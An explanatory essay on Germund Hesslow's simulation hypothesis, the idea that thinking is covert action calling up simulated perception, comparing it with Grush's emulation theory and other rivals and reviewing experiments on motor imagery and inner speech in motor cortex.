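# The simulation theory of conscious thought as covert action and perception

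## What the simulation hypothesis says

The simulation hypothesis is a theory in neuroscience which holds that thinking consists of simulated interaction with the environment. A person prepares an action without carrying it out, the prepared action triggers the perception that would normally follow, and this perception prompts another action that is also not carried out. Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University in Sweden, developed the idea in papers published in 1994, 2002 and 2012. The most compact statement is in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002). His 2012 paper calls the same view "simulation theory".

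Hesslow started from the puzzle that thinking looks like something only humans, or at most the higher primates, can do, yet no part of the brain seems to specialise in it. Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, points out that humans, monkeys, rats and cows share one basic brain design. Some human areas, including the prefrontal cortex, have grown larger, but they do not seem to contain any radically new type of circuit. If that is right, thinking must come from machinery that evolved for moving about and finding food, shelter and mates. This argument from economy gives a reason to look for thought in the motor and sensory systems, but does not show that it is there.

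The word "simulation" has several easily confused uses. The multidisciplinary glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* defines it broadly as running a process ahead of time, or again, outside the situation that normally triggers it, a definition all of its contributors endorsed. Hesslow's hypothesis is a specific claim about simulating actions and perceptions in this sense. The "simulation theory" of other minds, for which he cites a 1986 paper by Robert Gordon, is the separate idea that we understand other people by simulating their situation. The popular "simulation hypothesis" that we all live inside a computer simulation is unrelated to Hesslow's claim about brains.

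### The three assumptions

Hesslow rests the hypothesis on three assumptions:

1. Covert action: the brain's motor structures can become active much as they do in an ordinary action, while something stops the activity before any movement results.
2. Simulated perception: sensory areas can become active much as they do in ordinary perception, while the source of the activity lies within the brain.
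3. Anticipation: through learning, a prepared action comes to call up the perception that it would normally cause.

Hesslow uses "covert action" to mean only that signals can flow through the brain areas that prepare a movement even when they stop before producing it. In his lecture slides *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, Hesslow (2012) compares this to a radio that is on with the volume turned down, and to a car whose engine runs while the clutch keeps it from driving the wheels.

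A person who sees a tree may describe it, point at it, reach for it or draw it. Hesslow claims that in simulated perception, activity from within the brain can elicit the same range of behaviours, and he sees no need for an inner image that somebody then inspects. The rest of the hypothesis depends on a simulated perception working as a stimulus that can set off a further response.

Anticipation is possible because the sensory consequences of movement are largely predictable. Turning the head changes what the eyes take in, and walking produces touch in the soles of the feet. Hesslow thinks it would be extremely wasteful for an organism to make no use of this predictability. He allows that one perception can also call up another, as a word may call up a sound that has often accompanied it, but he emphasizes the link from action to perception. Without that link, a brain might produce stray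 covert actions and images, but nothing would carry it from one to the next. It is therefore awkward for the hypothesis that Hesslow found direct evidence scarcest for this link, both in 2002 and ten years later.

### Where an action can stop

The idea of an action that begins but never reaches the muscles is easier to understand given how the brain builds actions from smaller ones. In Hesslow's example, making a sandwich consists of slicing the bread, spreading the butter and putting on a slice of ham. Slicing the bread consists of many smaller movements, which in turn consist of contractions of single muscle cells. His slides break down drawing a triangle in the same way. The steps are getting a pen, getting paper and drawing. The drawing consists of a horizontal line and sloping ones, and the lowest level is the contraction of the brachioradialis, a forearm muscle.

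The frontal lobes have a matching order. Signals from the sensory areas reach the foremost part, the prefrontal cortex, which controls only the most global aspects of behaviour. From there, signals flow mainly backwards through the supplementary and premotor areas, which put the parts of a complex movement in sequence. They end in the primary motor cortex, where cells control single muscles or small muscle groups. The cerebellum and basal ganglia, which lie outside the cortex, help shape the commands along the way.

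An action can stop at several points. Hesslow puts the break before the primary motor cortex produces movement, and he calls a simulated action "essentially a suppressed or unfinished action". Someone who imagines bending a finger may suppress a command that is fully prepared, while someone who thinks of drawing a triangle may leave the action unfinished, before deciding which muscles to use.

The second case lets the hypothesis cover thoughts that involve no particular movement. Hesslow remarks that he can imagine going to Paris without going through the component movements, and that the sight of the Eiffel Tower then appears at once. "Going to Paris" is a covert action at the top of the hierarchy, and it evokes the sight of the tower directly. He therefore insists that anticipation involves more than an efference copy, a duplicate of the final motor command that travels to the sensory areas.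 Every stage of preparation, including the early and global ones, must be able to evoke perceptions.

It is harder to see how the brain would learn such a link than how it would learn one for a hand movement. When somebody knocks a glass off a table, the command and the crash occur within a second of each other, and it is easy to suppose that the brain connects them. But many hours and thousands of other actions separate setting out for Paris from seeing the tower, so some trace of the global command would have to be still active, or active again, on arrival. Hesslow's discussion of working memory could help explain this, since he argues that people can keep up an action for a long time and that the same should hold for simulated actions. But he does not apply this argument to the Paris case, so the hypothesis relies on abstract actions that it only partly explains.

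### The chain from situation to thought

Hesslow describes both acting and thinking with four letters. Capitals stand for things outside the brain: S for a situation or stimulus, R for a visible response. Small letters stand for brain activity: s for activity in the sensory areas, r for the preparation of a response. Ordinary behaviour then looks like this:

S1 → s1 → r1 → R1 → S2 → s2 → r2 → R2 → …

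Suppose a person faces a closed door, S1. Seeing it causes sensory activity s1, which prepares the response r1, pulling the handle. The preparation becomes the movement R1, which produces a new situation S2, an open doorway. Seeing the doorway causes sensory activity s2, which prepares the next response, walking through. In this sequence, the path from r1 to s2 runs through the muscles, the outside world, and the eyes.

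Suppose now that someone opens the door often, and that pulling the handle regularly gives the same result. Each time, r1 occurs and s2 follows soon after. The brain forms an association between the two, so that r1 comes to call up s2 without any help from the door. If something holds back the movement, the sequence can still go on:

S1 → s1 → r1 → s2 → r2 → s3 → …

Only the first item in this second chain lies outside the brain. Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001), in *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, also say that at the crucial step, other neural activity inhibits the movement, and the prepared response causes the next sensory state instead.

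Hesslow's diagrams show an arrow from r1 to s2, but his text adds that r1 calls up s2 "in the presence of s1". This qualification is necessary because pulling a handle has different results at a door and at a drawer. The brain therefore has to learn which perception follows from the present perception and the prepared action together: (s1, r1) → s2. The step from s2 to r2 requires no new learning, because a real open doorway already prompts walking through it, and the hypothesis assumes that a simulated one does the same.

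Because the links are independent, a brain can join links that it learned on different occasions. Suppose an animal has learned that movement m1 during sensation a leads to sensation b, and separately that movement m2 during b leads to c. It can then simulate m1 followed by m2, starting from a, and arrive at c, even if it has never made the two movements in a row. Hesslow explains how people imagine new things in a similar way. He has never flown an aeroplane, but he has sat in front of instrument panels, pulled levers and looked out of aeroplane windows, and he can combine such experiences to imagine flying.

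The chain has no built-in end and can continue until an outside stimulus interrupts it. It occurs during everyday activity as well as quiet reflection. According to Hesslow, most actions evoke their probable consequences while they are still being prepared, so people are always a few steps ahead of events in their thoughts. Simulation lets an organism try out a whole course of action before exposing its body to the result. Hesslow interprets solving puzzles such as the Tower of London, a task that involves moving balls between pouches, as a chain of this sort.

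### A silent conversation

In 2002 Hesslow worked through a three-stage example of talking to oneself that shows all the parts of the hypothesis together. The example below follows his route through the brain, but its words are invented for illustration.

The first stage is an ordinary exchange. Somebody asks, "What day is it?" The sound is the situation S1. It activates the primary auditory cortex and then Wernicke's area, a region important for understanding speech, and the activity in both areas is s1. This elicits a reply, r1, in Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that takes part in producing speech. The primary motor cortex then drives the muscles, and the person says "Wednesday", which is R1. Hesslow adds that people can answer a question this way and become conscious of having done so only a few hundred milliseconds later.

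In the second stage, the person is alone and talks aloud. The spoken "Wednesday" enters the speaker's own ears as S2. Like the question, it passes through the auditory cortex and Wernicke's area and can prompt a reply, such as "Then the bins go out tonight." For this, the brain needs only the regions that handle conversation with other people.

In the third stage, the person doesn't speak aloud. Broca's area prepares the word "Wednesday", and this preparation acts directly on the auditory cortex or on Wernicke's area without any movement. The person "hears" the word, which prompts them to prepare the remark about the bins. In the notation, r1 has called up s2, and s2 has prompted r2. This corresponds to what psychologists call inner speech, which Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, describes as a silent conversation with the self that many people report.

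For the last stage, Hesslow argues that silent speech should be possible if preparing an utterance can produce activity in the auditory regions. The example shows how inner speech could work on his assumptions, but it doesn't independently prove them. It is appealing because someone who accepts that people can answer questions, and can answer themselves aloud, has to accept only this one further connection. Hesslow also suggests that an inner conversation, which certainly seems conscious, could arise from steps that may each be unconscious.

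### Why nobody has to run the simulation

Hesslow expressly denies that some part of the brain, or a "self", runs simulations in the motor and sensory areas and reads off the results, as an engineer does with a computer. An inner agent that watched the simulation and drew conclusions from it would itself have to perceive and think, so a theory of thinking that relied on one would explain nothing. Philosophers call such an agent a homunculus, a little man in the head. In his slides, Hesslow also lists representations, internal models of the world, stored information and several other standard notions of cognitive science, and calls theories that use them homunculus theories in a new guise.

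His alternative has to explain how two jobs get done without the agent. The first is starting the simulation. It follows from the chain that whatever would start an overt action can also start a covert one, because both begin the same way. For example, seeing the door prepares the pull on the handle whether or not the pull takes place.

The other job is judging the outcome, which Hesslow explains through learned emotion. Suppose a cook is about to take hold of a pan that has been in the oven. Preparing to reach calls up the feel of hot metal. Because the cook has been burned before, this simulated feeling brings on a twinge of fear, which stops the reach. The simulated perception has the emotional effect that the real one would have had, without the cook comparing two options. Hesslow's own example is a rat that begins to turn towards a box resembling one where it received shocks. A pleasant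 simulated outcome can instead encourage an action. Simulated results may reward or punish simulated actions, with effects that may carry over to real ones, or they may serve as cues that favour one response over another.

The simulation hypothesis fits an old principle of learning theory, Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which seemingly purposeful behaviour is the product of selection by past consequences. The law does not easily explain why animals avoid an action that nobody has ever punished. Hesslow keeps the idea of selection but proposes that consequences select among simulated responses, before the animal carries any of them out.

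Hesslow does not claim to have worked out the hypothesis in full. He considers the role of emotion important but beyond the scope of his 2002 paper. The hypothesis also does not fully explain why people don't carry out the movements they imagine. Hesslow mentions the possibility that the cerebellum learns to suppress responses with bad consequences. That would explain why the cook, who is afraid, leaves the pan alone, but not why a person who pleasantly imagines a swim from an armchair, with nothing to fear from swimming, keeps their arms still. This gap is no reason to reintroduce an inner agent, since inhibition can be as mechanical as excitation, but the hypothesis largely takes the suppression of covert actions for granted.

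Whether the account avoids representations is partly a question of terminology. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, use what they call Hesslow's non-representational terminology, but concede that it is controversial whether an internal simulation should count as a representation. Hesslow accepts the term "internal model" if it means only a pattern of connections that happens to give the right outputs, but he avoids it because he thinks it sounds more explanatory than it is.

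### From Hume and Bain to the papers of 1994, 2002 and 2012

Hesslow presents the hypothesis as essentially a combination of old ideas, the oldest of which comes from David Hume. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divided everything in the mind into impressions, which include sensations and emotions as they first appear, and ideas, which are "the faint images of these in thinking and reasoning". Ideas have less force and liveliness than impressions, so on this view thinking of a colour is a weaker version of seeing it. This is the hypothesis's notion of simulated perception, but without any claim about the brain.

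The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain brought the brain into the theory, and all three assumptions are already present in his book *The Senses and the Intellect*, which Hesslow quotes in the 1868 edition. On perception, Bain held that a revived feeling occupies "the very same parts, and in the same manner, as the original feeling". On action, he wrote, "Thinking is restrained speaking or acting." On anticipation, he observed that people learn to associate their own actions with the effects that follow earlier than they learn almost any other association, as when they strike a blow and a noise and a fracture follow.

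Bastian disputed details of Bain's account in an 1869 reply, *On the 'Muscular Sense,' and on the Physiology of Thinking*. He assumed that people think mainly in language, and asked whether words return in thought "primarily as ideas of sound". Hesslow's account of silent conversation includes both movement and sound, since each inner word is first prepared as an utterance and then heard.

Bain's view of thought as restrained action became central to behaviourism, the school of psychology that sought to explain people and animals through their behaviour. The view later fell out of favour, partly because people paralysed by the drug curare could still think. Hesslow thinks the rejection may have been premature. Related ideas survived, and the review *Human Consciousness* traces them through the psychologist Edward Tolman, who described cognition as "covert trials", to the neurophysiologist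 David Ingvar, who measured blood flow in the brain. According to the review, Ingvar had practically formulated the idea of consciousness as anticipatory simulation decades ago, though he relied on imaging data that now appear to be of questionable quality.

Hesslow's first paper on the subject, *Will neuroscience explain consciousness?*, appeared in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 1994. He later cited it for the idea of an inner conversation made up of unconscious steps, and for the claim that simulation brings the experience of an inner world. The 2002 article stated the three assumptions, drew the chain and gathered evidence for each part. Between that article and the next, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) asked in *The inner world of a simple robot* whether a robot that simulates perception has an inner world in the sense that people do.

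In the 2012 paper, Hesslow extends the hypothesis to memory. He argues that recalling a place is much the same process as imagining it, and that a covert action such as "going to Paris" can set off either. He treats working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds, as a sustained covert action. On this view, a monkey that has seen where food was hidden keeps preparing to lift the right cover, and continues to "see" the food for as long as it does so.

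In 2002, Hesslow claimed that thinking consists of simulated interaction with the environment. The abstract of his 2012 paper repeats this nearly word for word, but a page later he quietly weakens the claim to cover "thinking, or at least some very important kinds of thinking". A single clear case of thought without covert action or simulated perception would refute the first version but only show a limit of the second. Hesslow does not say which kinds of thinking he would be willing to exclude.

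## Rival theories of what the brain runs when it thinks

In Hesslow's theory, a learned association turns a prepared action into the perception it would have caused, but he says little about how the association works. Some theorists who agree with him that thinking grew out of moving and perceiving propose a more elaborate mechanism for this step. Theorists in a separate tradition deny that most thinking involves action or perception.

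### Grush's emulator

Rick Grush, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, worked out the most detailed alternative. His motive is close to Hesslow's. Grush (2002) argued in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* that cognition is an enhancement of the machinery for sensing and acting, which would leave no great mystery about how it evolved. He took his description of that machinery from control theory, the branch of engineering for steering things such as ships and robot arms.

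In these terms, the motor centres of the brain are a controller, which turns a goal into commands, and the body is the system that carries them out. Sensory feedback arrives late, so in a fast reach the arm has already moved on by the time the brain receives information about its position. To compensate for this delay, the controller sends each command to the muscles and a copy of it, called an efference copy, to an emulator, which predicts the feedback before it arrives.

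Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, leaves open how an emulator predicts the result of a command. It could be a large associative memory, a table of past commands and their results in which the brain looks up the nearest match. Or it could be what he calls an articulated model, in which the firing of one group of neurons tracks the elbow's angle, another group tracks the arm's inertia, and connections make the groups affect each other as the real quantities do. He assumes something closer to an articulated model but considers the question empirical. Either kind has to keep learning, because limbs grow and muscles weaken.

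Predictions drift away from the truth unless something corrects them. For the correction Grush borrows the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with an unreliable measurement:

estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. For a single quantity it lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how uncertain each source is:

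gain = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

Suppose the brain tracks one number, how far a hand is to the right of the chest. It estimates that the hand is at 10 cm and issues a command to move it 5 cm further, so it predicts 15 cm. The sensors in the muscles and joints measure 19 cm. If the prediction has a variance of 1 and the measurement a variance of 3, the gain is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the new estimate is 15 + 0.25 × (19 − 15) = 16 cm. The estimate moves only a quarter of the way from the prediction to the measurement because the prediction has the lower variance. The brain then starts its next prediction from 16 cm.

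Grush's main evidence that brains do something like this is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues. People moved a hand they could not see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the error grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second, then shrank. A Kalman filter produces this pattern because early errors accumulate until feedback from the arm begins to correct them. Neither sensation alone nor prediction alone produces it.

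The same equipment can produce motor imagery after two changes. The brain stops the command before it moves the body, and it sets the gain to zero so that the senses have no influence on the estimate. Take the hand again, now lying still at 10 cm, while the controller issues three commands of 5 cm each that never reach the muscles. The senses go on reporting 10. Holding the gain fixed, for simplicity, gives these estimates in centimetres:

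| Gain | After first command | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 13.75 | 16.56 | 18.67 |
| 0 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

With a gain of 1, the estimate matches the sensory input and there is no imagery. With a gain of 0.25, the hand seems to move, but sensory input keeps pulling the estimate back. With a gain of 0, the estimate moves exactly as far as the commands would have moved a real hand, and Grush holds that this is imagining the movement.

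A Kalman filter would not reduce its gain to zero by itself while the senses still carried useful information, so something has to override it. Grush accepts this, and adds that some executive process must decide when to run the emulator offline and what state to start it in. He thinks any account of imagery would need such a process. Hesslow's account is supposed to work without one. But nothing in his 2012 paper corresponds to the gain, so he does not explain why, when a person imagines waving, the real sensation of their arm lying in their lap does not cancel the simulated one.

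### A pilot with no flight simulator

Grush contrasts his theory with what he calls the "simulation theory" of motor imagery, which he attributes to the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod and others. According to that theory, imagining a movement is nothing more than running the motor centres with their output to the muscles cut off. Grush compares this to a pilot who moves her hands and feet with neither an aircraft nor a flight simulator attached, so her commands produce no instrument readings.

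Grush argues that motor plans and sensations are different kinds of signal. A motor plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles over time. The feeling of a moving arm comes from receptors that measure stretch and tension, and there is no reason to expect the two signals to have even the same number of parameters. Only a body, or a model of one, can convert the first into the second. The difference is clearer in vision. Imagining twisting a "d" presumably involves the same twist of the hand as imagining twisting a "b", yet the images differ. In the earlier draft, he called a purely motor account of visual imagery a "non-starter".

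Another of Grush's examples is amputees who still feel the missing limb. Some can move the phantom at will. Others can't, and their limb was commonly paralysed for a time before the amputation. In his explanation, the emulator learned during the paralysis that every command leads to the same unchanging sensation, and it kept predicting this after the limb was gone. These patients can still plan a movement, since they know which one they are failing to make, but the plan produces no feeling of movement.

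The pattern is loose, since Grush heard it from a colleague in conversation and says it isn't a hard and fast rule, and the details may not support his version. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, also explain frozen phantoms by a forward model that has adapted, and suggest that what people normally feel of a limb is often its predicted state. But they report that many patients who can move the phantom at first lose the ability with time. Grush holds that after a sudden amputation the emulator receives no information, rather than information that nothing happened, so nothing causes it to change. The gradual loss suggests that the missing feedback does retrain it. Both accounts agree on the point that matters here, that a person can command a movement without feeling it happen.

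Does the objection touch Hesslow? Grush doesn't name him as a target, and I think it is fair to say that it misses him.

Grush attacks a simulation theory that has no step from command to sensation, but Hesslow's theory includes that step as its third assumption, anticipation. Anticipation also accounts for the two letters, because the result that a prepared action calls up depends on the current perception, so preparing to twist while seeing a "d" calls up a turned "d". A frozen phantom limb would mean that the brain has relearned the association and now expects no change after the command. The objection does show how much Hesslow's theory depends on anticipation, since without it a thinker would issue commands but sense no results, like Grush's pilot moving her hands in an empty room.

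### Hesslow's two replies

By 2012 internal models had become common in theories of motor control, but Hesslow was wary of them. One of his two reasons was that the phrase sounds more explanatory than it is. He compared it to the "dormitive virtue" of opium, from an old joke about a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. Saying that the brain foresees the result of an action because it has a model that foresees results is not much better. Hesslow did not object to a model that is only a pattern of connections, and added that the associations behind anticipation could explain how the brain builds one.

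The complaint is fair against a bare appeal to models, but less so against Grush, whose scheme specifies how an estimate should change when the senses become less reliable and when errors should peak. Hesslow's associations, as he states them, yield no such numerical predictions. But Grush wrote in 2004 that researchers had robustly tested the framework only in motor control. For imagery and reasoning, it was still mostly a proposal.

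In his other reply, which concerns the brain, Hesslow insists that the mechanisms of movement and perception carry out the simulation themselves, rather than a separate system such as the cerebellum. Grush leans towards the cerebellum as the site of the body's emulator, following a 1970 suggestion by Masao Ito. But one of Grush's own examples for vision, Bartlett Mel's robot Murphy, works the way Hesslow proposes. Its single grid of units receives the camera picture and, when the camera is off, produces the imagined one. Hesslow also gives the cerebellum a part in thinking, since he expects it to help time and coordinate covert actions as it does overt ones. Svensson and Ziemke (2004), in *Making Sense of Embodiment*, cite him among those who suggest that it takes part in anticipation.

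### Which part is about words

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. If a table of remembered commands and results can be an emulator, as Grush allows, then Hesslow's anticipation is one too, which makes his hypothesis an emulation theory. Svensson and Ziemke note that much of the literature uses "simulation" and "emulation" more or less interchangeably. The word "representation" causes similar confusion. For Grush, something is a representation if a system uses it to stand in for something else. The controller uses the emulator this way just by sending it the commands it would send to the body, so nothing inside the system has to interpret the representation. A simulated perception that prompts the same responses as a real one seems to meet this definition, even if Hesslow prefers another term.

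Some disagreements between the theories are empirical rather than verbal. If prediction has its own circuit, damage should be able to abolish imagery while leaving movement and perception largely intact. Otherwise, damage that abolishes imagery should also impair movement, perception or both. The clinical evidence was unclear when Grush wrote. In *Emulation Theory Offers Conceptual Gains but Needs Filters*, a commentary on his article, Reed, Grubb and Winkielman (2004) asked for a better account of how the brain implements emulation. They cited patients with impaired motor imagery but a healthy cerebellum, and others with cerebellar abnormalities but intact imagery. Grush answered that the first group may have damage in the motor areas that drive the emulator. He found the second group harder to explain, and could only suppose that the damage had missed the relevant regions.

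The two theories also differ over what the brain keeps track of. Besides emulators of a single sense, Grush proposes an "amodal" emulator, one not tied to any sense, which models the objects around the body and where they are. It can track an object that passes behind the head or a wall. Hesslow's chain contains only prepared actions and sensory activity. He might say that a person keeps track of a hidden object by continuing to prepare a turn towards it, as his monkey does with the covered food. This is plausible for one object, but a person tracking five objects hidden in different places would seem to need five preparations at once, or a quick rotation among them. An experiment could look for either.

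A third difference, by contrast, favours Hesslow's theory for its ambition, though not for its evidence. He wants every stage of preparing an action, including "going to Paris", to call up perceptions, whereas the commands in Grush's examples turn a hand or move a body through a room. Svensson and Ziemke call the general difficulty one of granularity, the level of detail at which a simulation runs. Imagining a movement seems to include much of the detail of making it, but solving the Tower of London puzzle seems to engage only the higher motor centres. People solving the puzzle may therefore simulate whole moves without the muscle work, though Svensson and Ziemke call this reading of the brain scans speculative.

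### Cotterill's two thresholds

Rodney Cotterill, a British biophysicist who worked in Denmark, independently reached nearly the same view as Hesslow, that thought is internally simulated interaction with the environment. He started from the observation that a nervous system acts on the outside world only by moving muscles. Even a single-celled creature, which has no nerves and so no reflexes, moves about and probes its surroundings. Cotterill therefore concluded that thinking evolved from self-paced probing rather than from reflexes.

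His paper *Cooperation of the basal ganglia, cerebellum, sensory cerebrum and hippocampus* (2001) adds a mechanism for holding back movement, which Hesslow largely takes for granted. Signals from the sensory areas converge on the motor areas, where they have to exceed a threshold to move a muscle. The basal ganglia and the cerebellum can prevent the movement by keeping the activity below that threshold. If the activity still exceeds a second, lower threshold, the result is a thought. A person who imagines a swim from an armchair would have activity between the two thresholds, and fear need not be involved. This is more specific than Hesslow's account, but it doesn't explain what keeps the activity between the thresholds for as long as a daydream lasts.

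### Carruthers and the language of thought

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts much of the simulation theory for conscious thought but rejects it for other thought. In *The Centered Mind* (2015), he argues that everything in the conscious stream of thought, including visual images, inner speech and imagined feelings, has a sensory basis. He interprets the research as showing that working memory consists of attention directed at sensory areas, which keeps their contents active. In his account, mental actions drive the stream. People shift their attention and rehearse movements and sentences, and forward models turn the rehearsed actions into images.

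Up to this point, Carruthers's account is almost the same as Hesslow's with Grush's mechanisms added. But Carruthers thinks that beliefs, goals and decisions are amodal and never conscious, and that they determine which mental action comes next. He also thinks abstract concepts can be bound into an image, so that a person imagines something *as* a dog or *as* a bank. On his view, someone who says inwardly "I'll go to the bank" has not yet decided anything, because further unconscious processing must turn the sentence into an intention. If Carruthers is right, Hesslow's weaker claim of 2012 holds for conscious reflection but leaves out the beliefs, goals and decisions that steer the chain of thought. Hesslow would reply that associations and learned emotion steer it.

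Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain that are neither sensory nor part of any spoken language. He held that images are too ambiguous to serve as thoughts. A picture of a man on a slope could equally show him climbing up or sliding down, and no picture can show merely that he is not there. Sentence-like symbols also explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, since both thoughts use the same parts in a different order.

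Hesslow can appeal to inner speech, which supplies the word "not" and a word order, but only for creatures that speak. In *The best game in town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defend the language of thought partly with studies of infants and animals that seem to reason by elimination, for instance by searching one hiding place after learning that the other is empty. The simulation hypothesis could explain this behaviour without symbols. A prepared reach towards the empty place calls up the sight of an empty place, which discourages that reach, so the other goes ahead. It is much harder to see how such a chain would produce a conclusion about primes or tax law, where no reach or sight bears on whether the conclusion follows.

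Grush's view falls somewhere between these camps. The contents of his amodal emulator resemble sentences in that objects and properties recombine freely, but they change according to how things move rather than by logic. He suspects that pictures and sentences are both poor metaphors for these contents, and admits he has no finished alternative.

A more modest amodal view is the rival hardest for the experiments to rule out. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that the motor system may become active during thought because activity spreads to it from amodal concepts, much as Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell but doesn't need saliva to recognise the sound. On that view, motor areas would become active whenever people think about actions, as Hesslow expects, but people could think just as well without that activity.

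## Experiments on covert action

The simulation hypothesis assumes that a covert action stops inside the brain. Some early behaviourists instead held that thinking consists of actual movements, mainly of the tongue and larynx, that are too small to notice.

A 1947 experiment made that claim very hard to maintain. Scott Smith, a physician, and his colleagues wanted to know whether curare, which surgical teams had begun using to relax patients' muscles, also dulls the mind. Smith, the only subject, took enough of the drug to paralyse his whole body, including his breathing muscles, and his colleagues kept him alive with artificial respiration. Once he could speak again, he reported that he had been awake and clear-headed throughout, and he could describe what had happened around him.

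Curare blocks signals from nerves to muscles, so Smith's thoughts could not have consisted of tiny tongue movements. His case alone refutes the claim that all thinking is muscular. But his brain could still prepare movements, so the experiment is compatible with Bain's idea that thinking is restrained action, provided the restraint happens inside the brain. Hesslow defends this version of the idea.

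Muscles often contract slightly during thought. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, describe how Edmund Jacobson used electrodes to detect faint contractions of the lips and tongue in people who were silently counting or recalling a poem. In a later experiment, the lips tensed more than the tongue when people silently rehearsed words such as "poppy", and the tongue tensed more for words such as "doll". These contractions vary with the content of the thought, yet Smith could think without them. Muscle activity can evidently correspond closely to a thought without being necessary for it, and the same may be true of activity in the brain's motor areas.

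### Imagined walks and hand movements

In 1989 Jean Decety and colleagues had blindfolded people walk to familiar places and mark with a stopwatch when they set out and when they thought they had arrived. The same people later imagined the walks, and each person's imagined times closely matched the real ones. One would expect this if imagining a walk meant preparing its steps one after another. But somebody who remembers how long a walk takes could produce the same times, and Hesslow himself calls evidence of this kind suggestive at best. Helen O'Shea and Aidan Moran also point out in a critical review, *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?* (2017), that matching times show only that the two processes take equally long overall, and they could still consist of different stages.

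Brain measurements provide more direct evidence. In 1977 Ingvar and Philipsson measured blood flow to estimate how active each area was. Both real and imagined hand movements increased activity in the frontal lobes in front of the primary motor cortex, but only real movements activated the primary motor cortex. This fits Hesslow's view that a covert action stops before it activates the primary motor cortex. Imaging was crude at the time, but later brain scans have also shown activity in the premotor and supplementary motor areas during imagined movement. In one such study, pianists used the same frontal and parietal areas whether they played a piece or imagined playing it.

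Experiments with magnetic stimulation suggest a different point at which the activity stops. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex can make a muscle twitch, and the readier the pathway to that muscle is, the weaker the pulse needed. In 1999 Luciano Fadiga and colleagues found that imagining a movement reduces the pulse strength needed for the relevant pathway. Hesslow concludes that imagining a movement weakly activates even the brain's final motor output. This does not quite follow, because some of the fibres running down to the spinal cord start in premotor areas, and greater readiness there could explain the effect, as Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues (2026) note in *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*. They add that studies using electrodes on the scalp have found no activity in the primary motor cortex during imagery.

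The simulation hypothesis can hold whether or not the primary motor cortex takes part in imagery, because an action counts as covert at whatever stage it stops, as long as no movement follows. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute on this point. The role of the primary motor cortex matters more for theories on which imagining a movement is the same process as performing it, stopped only at the last moment.

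In 2002, Schwoebel and colleagues described a man with damage to the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain. When they asked him only to imagine a hand movement, he made the movement without knowing it. Hesslow thinks this clearly suggests that an imagined movement is the same as a real one except that something suppresses its execution. On this interpretation, the man had lost the suppression. But he was only one patient, and the interpretation assumes that he was imagining the movement. O'Shea and Moran report that injury to the lower part of the parietal lobe can severely weaken or destroy the ability to form accurate images of movement. A patient with this impairment might simply move when asked to imagine moving.

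Healthy people can make similar slips. *Why motor imagery is not really motoric* (Bach, Frank and Kunde, 2022) describes experiments by Colton and colleagues in which people imagined sequences of finger movements while keeping their fingers still. When a picture unexpectedly showed the movement they were imagining, they sometimes made it, against instructions. When the picture showed a different movement, they slipped less often than usual. Imagining a movement seems to have raised motor activity to just below the level needed to make it, and seeing the matching picture seems to have raised it further. This would fit Cotterill's idea that a thought is motor activity between two thresholds.

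### Inner speech in motor cortex

Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so an area active in both speaking and imagining speech might contain different neurons for each. Electrodes inside the cortex can show far better whether the same neurons are involved. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from four people who had received implants in a trial of devices for restoring communication. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and one had had a stroke. Three of the four could still produce sounds, but strangers could not understand them. The fourth, called T17 in the paper, could move only his eyes.

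Each person had two to six arrays of 64 electrodes along the precentral gyrus, the strip of cortex that contains much of the primary motor and premotor areas. In separate blocks, they tried to say seven short words aloud, mouthed them, imagined them in three ways that emphasised either movement or sound, listened to them, and read them silently. A simple statistical program then used half a second of neural activity to predict the word. Chance accuracy was 14.3%. For participant T12, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, the program correctly identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying.

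To compare the two signals, the researchers listed how far each electrode's signal departed from its average for each word. Suppose that trying to say a word changes the activity at three electrodes by +10, −4 and −6 units, and imagining it changes the activity by +5.2, −2.1 and −3.1. The two lists are almost perfectly correlated because the changes are in nearly the same proportions, but those in the second list are only about half as large. In the recordings, attempted and inner speech were highly correlated in nearly all the arrays that responded to inner speech. The patterns for inner speech were smaller, and in one of T12's arrays the distances between words were about 52% of those in attempted speech. Inner speech therefore looked like a weaker version of attempted speech in the same population of neurons.

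The signals also differed in a way that did not depend on the word. Firing rates drift during a recording session, so Kunz and colleagues ran a further experiment that mixed attempted and imagined words at random. They then calculated

motor-intent direction = average pattern when attempting − average pattern when imagining

where each average covers all seven words. The shift along this direction was about as large as the differences between words in three participants and larger in the fourth. When the researchers removed it from the data, the program could still identify the words about as well as before, but it was significantly worse at telling whether the person had attempted or only imagined them. The shift also appeared in T17, whose mouth did not move in either case. It therefore can't be merely a result of feeling or hearing oneself speak.

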